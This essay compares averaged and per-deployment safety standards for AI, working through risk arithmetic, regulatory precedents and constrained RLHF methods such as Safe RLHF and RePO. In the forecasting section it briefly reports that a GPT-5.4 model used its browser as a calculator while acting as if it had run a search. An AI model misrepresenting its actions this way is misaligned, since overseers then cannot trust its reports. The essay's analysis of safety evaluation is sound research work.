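# Whether AI safety standards should hold on average over time or at every deployment

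## The two standards and what counts as a deployment

A safety standard for artificial intelligence limits the harm that a developer or operator may risk when it puts a system to use. An averaged standard limits the mean risk across many deployments or over a period such as a year. A per-deployment, or point-wise, standard limits the risk of each deployment. Risk here means expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its severity, based on the information available at the time. A deployment may be as large as the public release of a model or as small as one reply to one user.

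The same set of deployments can meet an average standard and fail a per-deployment one. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 deployments. The chance of a serious accident is one in a million in 999 of them and one in a hundred in the other. The mean chance is then about 1.1 in 100,000. A regulator who limited the average to 2 in 100,000 would pass the set. A regulator who limited every deployment to 1 in 10,000 would reject it, because one deployment's risk is 100 times that limit.

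The regulator who rejects the set is using the looser number, since 1 in 10,000 is five times 2 in 100,000. The regulators disagree because a single deployment holds about 91 percent of the total risk, not because one regulator is stricter. The averaged standard spreads that risk over 999 other deployments that have almost none. The verdicts would reverse if all 1,000 deployments carried a risk of 5 in 100,000, since each would meet the per-deployment limit but the set would fail the averaged one.

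US workplace law already uses both kinds of standard. Under the air-quality rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a worker's exposure to certain substances must "at no time exceed" a ceiling. For other substances, the limit applies to average exposure over eight hours, so clean air in the afternoon can offset an hour of high exposure in the morning.

### The standards in symbols

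Number the deployments from 1 to n and write rᵢ for the risk of deployment i. In the example every serious accident counts as one unit of harm, so rᵢ is simply the probability of an accident. The averaged standard at level α is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n ≤ α

and the per-deployment standard at level α is

rᵢ ≤ α for every i.

Any set of deployments that meets the per-deployment standard also meets the averaged one at the same α. If no rᵢ is larger than α, the n risks sum to at most nα, so their mean is at most α. The reverse does not hold. With α at 2 in 100,000, the 1,000 deployments meet the averaged standard even though one of them has a risk of 500 times α.

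If every deployment meets a limit, so does their mean, however the deployments are weighted (for example, by how heavily each is used). The weighting matters because a mean depends on the mix of uses as well as on the system. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example from chatbot testing. A model that refuses 90 percent of test requests for sexual content and 90 percent of those involving violence or extremism gets the same score on both, but the expected frequency of harmful exposure differs by an order of magnitude because one kind of request is much more common in real use. A shift in what users ask for can therefore push an average over its limit, or back under it, with no change to the model.

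An averaged standard constrains individual deployments only weakly. By Markov's inequality, if the mean risk is at most α, the share of deployments with a risk of t or more is at most α/t. This is because if k of n deployments each have a risk of at least t, they contribute at least kt to the total risk. That total is at most nα, so k/n is at most α/t.

In the example, an averaged limit of 2 in 100,000 allows as many as 200 of 1,000 deployments to have a risk of 1 in 10,000 or more, or two to have a risk of 1 in 100. The limit would be met exactly if 200 deployments had a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other 800 had none. The protection for any one deployment also weakens as the set grows, because the largest risk that a single deployment can carry is nα. That is 2 in 100 for a set of 1,000. For a set of 50,000 it reaches 1, so the same averaged limit allows one deployment that is certain to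 end in a serious accident.

### A limit on risk still allows accidents

A per-deployment standard limits the risk of each deployment but does not guarantee that none will do harm. A deployment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and sometimes the accident will happen, so an accident does not prove that anyone broke the standard. These permitted risks also accumulate over many deployments. A deployment with a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident breaks the limit from the moment it starts, but 99 times in 100 it ends without incident, so a record without accidents does not prove that everyone met the standard.

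Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, state a standard of this kind for AI systems that keep producing new behaviours without a fixed goal. They define the risk of an output as its expected harm given what an observer can predict at the time, and consider the output acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold. They also point out that such a certificate can go out of date, because the same system may later produce a stranger output whose risk exceeds the threshold.

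The words "given what an observer can predict" matter because, as Dawid (2014) argues in *On Individual Risk*, the risk of a single case is relative to a stated body of information. His example is the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next twelve months. We could start with the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, then narrow the group to people who also smoke, drink and exercise as he does. Each added detail changes the estimate, and with enough of them Sam is the only person left in the group. Under suitable conditions, forecasts that use more detailed information scatter around the coarser forecasts and keep the same average.

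A per-deployment standard can therefore favour a developer who does not look closely, unless it also specifies what the developer must find out. Suppose the developer in the example knows that one of its 1,000 deployments is dangerous but has no idea which. Its best estimate for each is then the mean, 1.1 in 100,000, and all 1,000 pass the limit of 1 in 10,000. If an investigation finds the dangerous one, that deployment fails, although neither the deployment nor the mean has changed. An averaged standard avoids this problem, provided the estimates are right on average.

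Averages are also easier to check. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure the probability of a single event. With enough data, though, anyone can measure the average over a large class of similar events and compare it with the forecasts. But passing that check may mean little. Dawid describes a forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains every second day. These forecasts are right on average but don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

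### Three kinds of averaging

Much of the confusion about averages in safety arises because "average" can refer to three different calculations. The averaged standard takes a mean over deployments or over time, expected harm takes one over the possible outcomes of a single deployment, and many public-health and nuclear measures take one over the people exposed. A standard can use any of these without the others.

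Averaging over outcomes is the easiest kind of averaging to miss because it is part of the definition of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk from criminals who misuse an AI model. For each route of attack, it multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm of one success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It then adds up the routes. On this measure, a 1 in 100 chance of a billion-dollar loss equals a certain loss of ten million dollars. Per-deployment and averaged limits on expected harm both treat the two as equal. Anyone who thinks the billion-dollar case is worse, as many people do with severe failures, is objecting to the use of expected harm, and switching from one standard to the other will not resolve that objection.

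Averaging over people can also hide a high risk to a few of them. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the arithmetic mean of its members' risks. If a medical chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 100 face a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm and the rest face none, the average risk is 1 in 100,000, which is not the risk any user faces. Some regulators therefore set stricter limits for the people most at risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that US oil and gas facilities must observe stricter thresholds for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

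An average over people also differs from a total. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used both. Its staff observed that they used the risk to an average individual to compare reactors with the agency's health objectives, but added up the risk to everyone in regulatory and environmental analyses (NRC, 1998). If the population near a plant doubles and the new residents face the same risk as the old ones, the average stays the same and the total doubles.

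### The choice of unit

A risk limit is meaningful only if it specifies the unit over which risk is measured. Koessler and colleagues quote a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and a British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year for the death of a member of the public. Engineers in those fields settled on flight-hours and plant-years long ago, but AI has several candidate units and no agreed choice among them.

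Legislators have mostly defined deployment as the release of a model. Under California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and it must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of deployment. An earlier text, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also counted the use of a frontier model as deployment.

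The same model can be released in different ways. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by a factor for the release conditions. The factor is 1 for public access through an API and lower where the developer restricts access, and it can be higher where anyone may download the model and remove its safeguards. A per-deployment limit could therefore accept a model for a few vetted customers and reject the same model for the public.

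Whether a chatbot meets a safety standard can depend on the unit used to measure risk, and a hypothetical example shows how much the unit matters. In one month, the chatbot handles a million sessions. Of these, 990,000 take place in an office writing tool, where the chance of serious harm is 1 in 10 million per session. The other 10,000 take place in a wellbeing app, where 9,800 short sessions carry a risk of 1 in a million each and 200 very long ones carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 each. Each long session contains 200 chatbot messages, and for simplicity every message adds the same risk. The limit is 1 in 100,000, whichever unit is used.

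| Meaning of "deployment" | Figure to compare with the limit | Value per 100,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Mean risk per session, all sessions | 0.03 | Passes |
| Use setting | Mean risk per session, wellbeing app | 2.1 | Fails |
| Session | Risk of one long session | 100 | Fails |
| Action | Risk of one message in a long session | 0.5 | Passes |

Two separate effects produce this pattern. Moving from the release to the session exposes differences in risk that were averaged out in the release's mean. A "per-deployment" limit on the mean risk of each release is therefore an average limit on sessions, and low-risk sessions can offset high-risk ones. Moving from the session to the message lowers the risk of each unit because the unit is smaller, so the same limit becomes far too loose. To keep a 200-message session within 1 in 100,000, the limit per message would have to be about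 1 in 20 million. The size of the unit also matters at the top of the table. If the limit applied to the release's total risk for the month, about 0.3 expected cases of serious harm, the release would exceed it by a factor of roughly 30,000.

Real chatbots show some of the same features. Heise online's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* reports that, by OpenAI's count, possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07 percent of weekly users but only 0.01 percent of messages. Risk also varies within a session. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones, so ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at first and give an unsafe answer many messages later.

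An assessor also cannot always judge a message by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but alarming after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, including signs from a separate conversation. When the signs come from a separate conversation, even the session is too small a unit, and the natural unit is one user over some period of time. Using smaller units does not eliminate averaging either. OSHA sets ceilings that exposure may never exceed, but where an employer cannot monitor the air continuously, it has the employer assess the ceiling as a fifteen-minute average.

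## How safe results can offset unsafe ones in an average

Offsetting is easiest to see in language model training, where researchers can score every answer and compare the individual scores with their mean. In this section, a deployment means one answer to one prompt.

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but doesn't help its users.

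### Safe RLHF and its limit on average cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers ranked answers to the same prompt once for each. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise.

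Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, R(x, y), on the helpfulness rankings to score answer y to prompt x. They trained a cost model, C(x, y), on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. A positive cost means the answer is unsafe, and a negative cost means it is safe.

They first wrote the safety requirement as a per-deployment standard:

maximise the mean of R(x, y), subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and answer y.

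They then replaced the limit on every answer with a limit on the average:

mean of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0,

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. Their reason was practical, since reinforcement learning offers no simple way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for the relaxation in later work. The averaged standard came in because it was easier to train against, and nobody had to argue that a safe answer makes up for an unsafe one.

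A Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforces the limit. It sets how heavily a unit of cost counts against a unit of reward. In symbols, the trainer solves

min over models, max over λ ≥ 0, of: −(mean of R) + λ × (mean of C + d).

Training alternates between adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher on R − λC and adjusting λ. If the mean cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next model update. If the mean cost is under the limit, λ falls and training focuses more on helpfulness.

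Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023, in three rounds this way. By human labels, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Seven versions trained with fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well. An averaged limit can therefore accompany a large reduction in harm, although some of the reduction came from attack prompts that the researchers added from the second round onward.

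### Two prompts that pass together

Suppose a model answers two prompts. It refuses to help with a burglary, and the cost model scores that answer −3. It then gives out a stranger's home address, which the cost model scores +2. The mean score is (−3 + 2) / 2 = −0.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

Negative scores allow stronger offsetting than in the earlier example of 1,000 deployments. Risk there could not fall below zero, so the 999 safer deployments lowered the average without cancelling any of the dangerous one's harm. Here, a cost of −3 cancels a cost of +2 in the arithmetic, but the refusal has not undone any harm to the person whose address the model gave out. It is only further from the boundary than a refusal scored −1. If the model phrases the refusal more firmly and its cost drops to −6, the cost of the other answer can rise to +5 without changing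 the mean of −0.5.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety interference" and report observing it during training. Once the average harmfulness score met the limit, training favoured helpfulness and the number of unsafe answers rose. In the last steps of Safe RLHF training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe.

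### Counting only the unsafe answers

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) prevents this offsetting by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0). The safe answer in the pair now scores 0 and the unsafe one still scores 2, so the mean is 1 and the pair fails.

This works because the mean of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. A limit of 0 on the mean of the positive costs is therefore the same as a limit of 0 on the cost of every answer. A looser limit allows offsetting again. If the limit were 0.1, an answer with a cost of +2 would pass if it were averaged with 19 safe ones.

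In each batch, RePO separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones. It scores safe answers on helpfulness alone, and unsafe ones on helpfulness minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ can only rise, whereas in Safe RLHF it falls when answers are safe enough on average. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a strict limit on every answer, but the proof requires that λ can grow without bound. In practice they cap it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty for an unsafe answer.

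They tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and Meta's small Llama 3.2-3B model, using prompts from the Safe RLHF team's dataset. They compared it with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which both limit average cost. SACPO trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The table shows the results on test prompts from the same dataset, scored by Safe RLHF's reward and cost models.

| Starting model | Training | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Unsafe answers |
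|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 56.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% |

In the Safe RLHF version of Llama, safe answers offset unsafe ones. Its mean cost of −6.92 is far below the limit of 0, yet the same cost model classifies almost a quarter of its answers as unsafe. RePO reduces that share to 8.5 percent. It does not eliminate unsafe answers on either model, so it falls short of the strict standard that it approximates.

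Measured by mean reward, both RePO models were slightly more helpful than the models they started from, while both Safe RLHF models were less helpful. SACPO made Llama more helpful than RePO did, but its mean cost of 4.12 exceeds even the averaged limit.

Some of the gap between RePO and Safe RLHF may come from differences other than the max(C, 0) rule, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that rule alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama, they trained both models themselves, but the learning rate for Safe RLHF was less than half the rate for RePO.

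### Later methods, most of which still average

Researchers have since changed the safety constraint in several ways, but most of the new versions still limit an average. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a limit on expected cost as the standard form of the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduced HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical guarantee. The developer sets aside some prompts, trains the model under a pessimistic limit, and then uses those prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on mean cost. If the bound is over the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. In 30 trials that allowed a 10 percent chance of failure, it never returned a model whose mean cost was over the limit. In a single run at each of five limits,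 HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, the guarantee covers only the mean. If half of a model's answers have a cost of −3 and half have a cost of +2, the mean is −0.5, and more testing only makes the developer more certain of that mean.

It also matters whether a method averages costs before or after setting negative values to zero. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) propose CS-RLHF, which penalises max(mean cost − limit, 0), whereas RePO penalises the mean of max(C, 0). CS-RLHF averages first, so the −3 and +2 cancel and the pair incurs no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

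*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. LARA estimates λ from a small set of prompts, then uses R − λC to choose among candidate answers as the model responds. The limit is again on expected cost.

Other methods concentrate on the worst answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that optimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst outcomes, which are a chosen fraction of all outcomes. CVaR detects unsafe answers only if they make up enough of that fraction. The next table applies several measures to two sets of answers with a limit of 0. Each safe answer scores −3 and each unsafe one scores +2. The confidence bound assumes 4,000 test answers and 90 percent confidence.

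| Measure | Method | Half the answers unsafe | One in 100 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Safe RLHF, CS-RLHF, LARA | −0.50, passes | −2.95, passes |
| Upper bound on mean cost | HC-RLHF | −0.45, passes | −2.94, passes |
| Mean of the worst tenth | CVaR | +2.00, fails | −2.50, passes |
| Mean of positive costs | RePO | +1.00, fails | +0.02, fails |

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method that is harder to classify because it compares whole distributions of cost, a score for harm. RAD aims to make the new model better than a reference model at every rank, from its safest answer to its most harmful. This is stricter than comparing means, but it pools the prompts. Suppose the reference model's answers have costs of −3 on prompt A and +2 on prompt B, and the new model's have costs of +1 on A and −4 on B. The new model is better at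 both ranks, since −4 is lower than −3 and +1 is lower than +2, but its answer to prompt A has gone from safe to unsafe.

The version of RAD used in training is also looser than its aim. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a set amount. It subtracts nothing for ranks where the new model is worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such ranks have usually almost disappeared by the end of training, but the constraint still allows them.

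In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, 97 percent of answers were safe by the cost model's scores with CVaR weighting, which focuses on the worst answers, against 93 percent for Safe RLHF. But the CVaR version had a higher average cost and lost to Safe RLHF more often on helpfulness. With equal weight on all ranks, 92 percent of RAD's answers were safe, no better than Safe RLHF.

### New prompts and wrong scores

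RePO's limit applies to every answer, but only for the prompts in the training data and only as the cost model scores them. Peng and colleagues also tested RePO on four sets of prompts from outside the training data, using GPT-4o as the judge because they doubted that the cost model would be accurate there. The RePO version of Alpaca gave answers that GPT-4o rated safe to 94 percent of 100 prompts from the original dataset, 85 percent of malicious instructions, 67 percent of requests for hate speech and 49 percent of prompts about physical safety, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque.

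RePO still did better than Safe RLHF on all four outside sets, where Safe RLHF's share of safe answers ranged from 22 to 66 percent. RePO therefore kept its advantage over a limit on the average, but it was still far from safe on every answer. SACPO did better than RePO on the controversial topics set, which has only 40 prompts, with 80.5 percent safe answers compared with RePO's 67.5 percent.

RAD's advantage also shrank on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests held out of training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6 percent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 percent, and the rest were ties. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

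HC-RLHF's guarantee can also fail when use shifts, as any limit on an average can, because it assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. A model that actually met the limit on every familiar kind of prompt would still meet it if the mix changed, but it could exceed the limit on new kinds of prompt, as RePO's results on physical safety show.

The other difficulty is that the cost model makes errors. Its classifications matched the human safety labels on about 96 percent of test answers in the first round of Safe RLHF, and on about 85 percent in the next two rounds. Even the first round's error rate of about 4 percent is as large as the share of answers that the cost model classified as unsafe after RePO training on Alpaca. When a cost model classifies 4 percent of answers as unsafe, the true share could easily be half or double that.

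Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors when they had human experts review 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 answers safe. The experts judged at least 714 safe, so the cost model had rejected more than 600 harmless answers. One cause is sensitivity to alarming words. The cost model rated a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the reply mentioned picking a lock.

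The training data is another cause. With k answers to a prompt, the cost model learns from k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, and the comparisons can lead it to score the less cautious of two safe answers as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model and chose their own test prompts, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

False alarms do more harm when only positive costs count. Suppose a safe answer has a true cost of −1, and the cost model scores it +1 half the time and −3 the other half. The mean score is −1, which is correct. But RePO counts the −3 scores as zero, which raises the mean to 0.5. It therefore penalises a safe answer, and training moves the model towards blander replies or refusals. The outside prompt sets cannot show how often this happens, because they contain unsafe or contentious requests and few harmless ones that sound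 dangerous. Missed harms are a problem for both methods. If the cost model scores a harmful answer −1, RePO trains the model on that answer purely for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF goes further by counting the score as a credit.

A better cost model may therefore matter as much as a better constraint. CS-RLHF keeps the averaged limit but uses a cost model trained directly on safe and unsafe labels. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, it gave 106 safe answers, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. That test used the new cost model to score the answers, which probably favored CS-RLHF. Human evaluators compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts and preferred CS-RLHF on harmlessness by a smaller margin, with a win rate of 59 percent.

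### The case for allowing offsets

The best argument for an averaged limit is that it lets a developer reduce harm where doing so loses the least helpfulness. Suppose a chatbot gets equal numbers of questions about drug doses and about locks, and the limit is 2 units of expected harm per answer. A full answer has 3 units of expected harm if it is about doses and 2 if it is about locks. Removing one unit of harm makes a dose answer 10 units less helpful, because patients need the details, but makes a lock answer only 1 unit less helpful. The developer can meet an averaged limit by removing one unit from each lock answer, whereas a limit on every answer would require removing it from each dose answer.

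If the limit applies to every answer, the developer must weaken the dose answers. Each pair of answers then carries 2 + 2 = 4 units of harm and loses 10 units of helpfulness. If the limit applies to the mean, the developer can weaken the lock answers instead. Each pair then carries 3 + 1 = 4 units of harm and loses only 1 unit of helpfulness. Total harm is the same, and the chatbot is far more useful under the limit on the mean, but the people who ask about doses bear more of the risk.

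The multiplier in Safe RLHF makes such trade-offs automatically. Chittepu and colleagues interpret λ in LARA as a "shadow price for harmfulness", the amount of helpfulness gained by permitting one more unit of harm. Because λ is the same for every prompt, the developer never gives up a lot of helpfulness to prevent harm on one prompt when preventing as much harm on another would sacrifice little. Pandit and colleagues add that a limit on every answer makes training depend on the single worst violation, which they consider brittle.

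It is unclear how much a strict limit reduces usefulness. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that making language models safer without weakening their general abilities is still difficult. RAD's CVaR version lost helpfulness, but RePO did not, and in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the offsets that Safe RLHF allowed produced no extra helpfulness. The argument for allowing offsets is stronger when the cost model makes many false alarms, because a strict limit then forbids hundreds of harmless answers without preventing any harm.

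The argument also requires a score that measures harm. In the example of doses and locks, giving weaker answers about locks prevents real harm. A refusal whose harm score falls from −3 to −6 prevents none, so it should not offset an answer that reveals someone's address. A developer who accepts the case for offsets can still set negative scores to zero, as RePO does, and then allow a small positive mean. This lets a reduction in one real harm offset an increase in another and leaves some room for false alarms, but it gives no credit for making a safe answer look even safer.

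## How each standard treats rare severe failures

Two systems can have the same expected harm even though one has frequent small accidents and the other has rare disasters. Suppose System A does 1 unit of harm once in 1,000 uses, and System B does 1,000,000 units once in a billion uses. The expected harm per use is

System A: 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001

System B: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.001

Here, a deployment means one use of a system, such as one query to a language model. Systems A and B both meet an averaged limit of 0.001. They also meet a per-deployment limit of 0.001, because every use of either system carries the same risk. B's failures are a million times more severe than A's but a million times less likely, so the risks are equal without low-risk uses offsetting high-risk ones.

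Over a billion uses, each system is expected to do a million units of harm, so a regulator who cares only about that total has no reason to prefer A. But A's harm comes in about a million small accidents, and its operator will probably notice the first few within several thousand uses and can then start fixing the cause. B's operator may learn of the defect only from the disaster itself. Even after a billion uses, there is a 37 percent chance that B has done no harm.

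### Averaging only the worst cases

One way to tell the systems apart is to compare their conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean harm over a chosen share of the worst cases. If q(u) is the level of harm that a share u of uses does not exceed, then for the worst share ε,

CVaR = (1/ε) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − ε to 1.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, so with ε = 1 it is the ordinary mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes how a developer can use CVaR as a safety constraint by requiring it to stay below a set level.

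CVaR separates the two systems only if it averages over a small enough share of the worst uses. The worst 1 in 1,000 of a billion uses is a million uses. For System A, about a million uses do 1 unit of harm each, so the mean is 1. For System B, one use does a million units and the other 999,999 do none, so the mean is also 1.

| Uses included in the mean | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.001 |
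| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 |
| Worst 1 in a billion | 1 | 1,000,000 |

According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, studies of energy systems often use shares between 1 and 10 percent, which are far too large to separate A from B. The paper gives no rule for choosing the share for a language model.

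Estimating CVaR for a smaller share of the worst uses requires more evidence. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that CVaR depends on the events that people observe least often. A tester who runs System B ten million times has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure. In that case, the tester would estimate the CVaR for the worst 1 in a million uses as zero, when it is actually 1,000.

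A regulator can also apply CVaR to the risks of different deployments, as a compromise between the two standards. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the mean risk was 1.1 in 100,000 and the largest was 1 in 100. The mean over the worst ten deployments is about 1 in 1,000. The averaged standard takes the mean over all 1,000 deployments, while the per-deployment standard considers only the worst one. By choosing a share in between, the regulator sets how many safer deployments may offset a dangerous one.

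### Heavy tails

CVaR and expected harm are useful only if the mean is finite, and some distributions have no finite mean. Suppose a system can fail at several levels of severity, and each level does ten times as much harm as the level below it but is a tenth as likely. It does 1 unit of harm once in 1,000 uses, 10 units once in 10,000 uses, and so on up to 1,000,000 units once in a billion. Each of these seven levels adds 0.001 to the expected harm, for a total of 0.007. If the levels went on forever, the expected harm would be infinite.

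A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcomes get larger. Only the heaviest tails have an infinite mean, and the mean of actual harm is finite because a system cannot destroy more than exists. But that mean may depend mostly on failures close to this upper limit. If each level in the example were a fifth as likely as the level below it, instead of a tenth, the expected harm would be 0.127, and the two worst levels would account for three-quarters of it. There is about a two-in-three chance that neither would occur in a million test uses. A tester who saw neither would typically estimate the expected harm at about 0.03, a quarter of the true figure.

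Averages are usually easier to check than individual risks because they settle down as cases accumulate. Much of that advantage is lost when harm has a heavy tail, because one late disaster can outweigh everything before it. A per-deployment limit on expected harm has the same problem. So does a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst cases, which is infinite whenever the overall mean is. A regulator can still limit the probability that harm exceeds a stated level, because that probability is always finite.

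### Harm that ends the series

After a severe failure, an average over time falls only if the system keeps running. If a system does 100 units of repairable harm on its first day and none on the next 999 days, its daily average falls to 0.1. If the failure on the first day destroys the system, the average stays at 100 because no safe days follow.

Irreversible losses can also make the average across many operators a poor predictor of what happens to any one of them. Suppose 1,000 firms each let an AI agent manage a fund. Each year, each fund has a 99 percent chance of growing by 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The expected value of a fund grows by 8.9 percent a year and, after a century, is about 5,000 times the original amount. By then, about 63 percent of the funds are empty. The mean is still high because the surviving funds have grown almost 14,000-fold.

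A regulator may still find the average across firms useful if they fail independently, since ten failures in a year leave 990 firms in business. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and a single flaw would make them all fail at once, the regulator faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing every firm. The mean loss and each firm's own risk are unchanged, so applying either standard gives the same result as before. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, models such a group of agents and finds that a shared model sets a minimum CVaR for the whole group that adding more agents cannot reduce.

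Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detecting and reversing failures cannot replace preventing them when the harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop an irreversible action before it takes effect, which already implies much of the conclusion. The result does not apply, for example, to a bank that holds every large payment until an employee approves it.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

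Both standards need estimates of failures that may never occur in testing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use large language models so heavily that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to appear after release.

A developer can start by running a new model on past conversations and counting its failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this at OpenAI for several GPT-5 models. The forecasts of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This method suits frequent failures like System A's. But Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic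 failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, so they define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the request's elicitation probability for compliance is 0.001. A single test would almost certainly record a refusal and miss the risk.

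They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities, which is what a regulator needs to check a limit on every query. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

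When this probability is small, it is close to n times the mean probability, so it also shows roughly whether the deployment meets a limit on the average.

Their forecasting method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. For a wide class of distributions, the highest scores should lie close to such a line, so they extend it to forecast scores for rarer queries.

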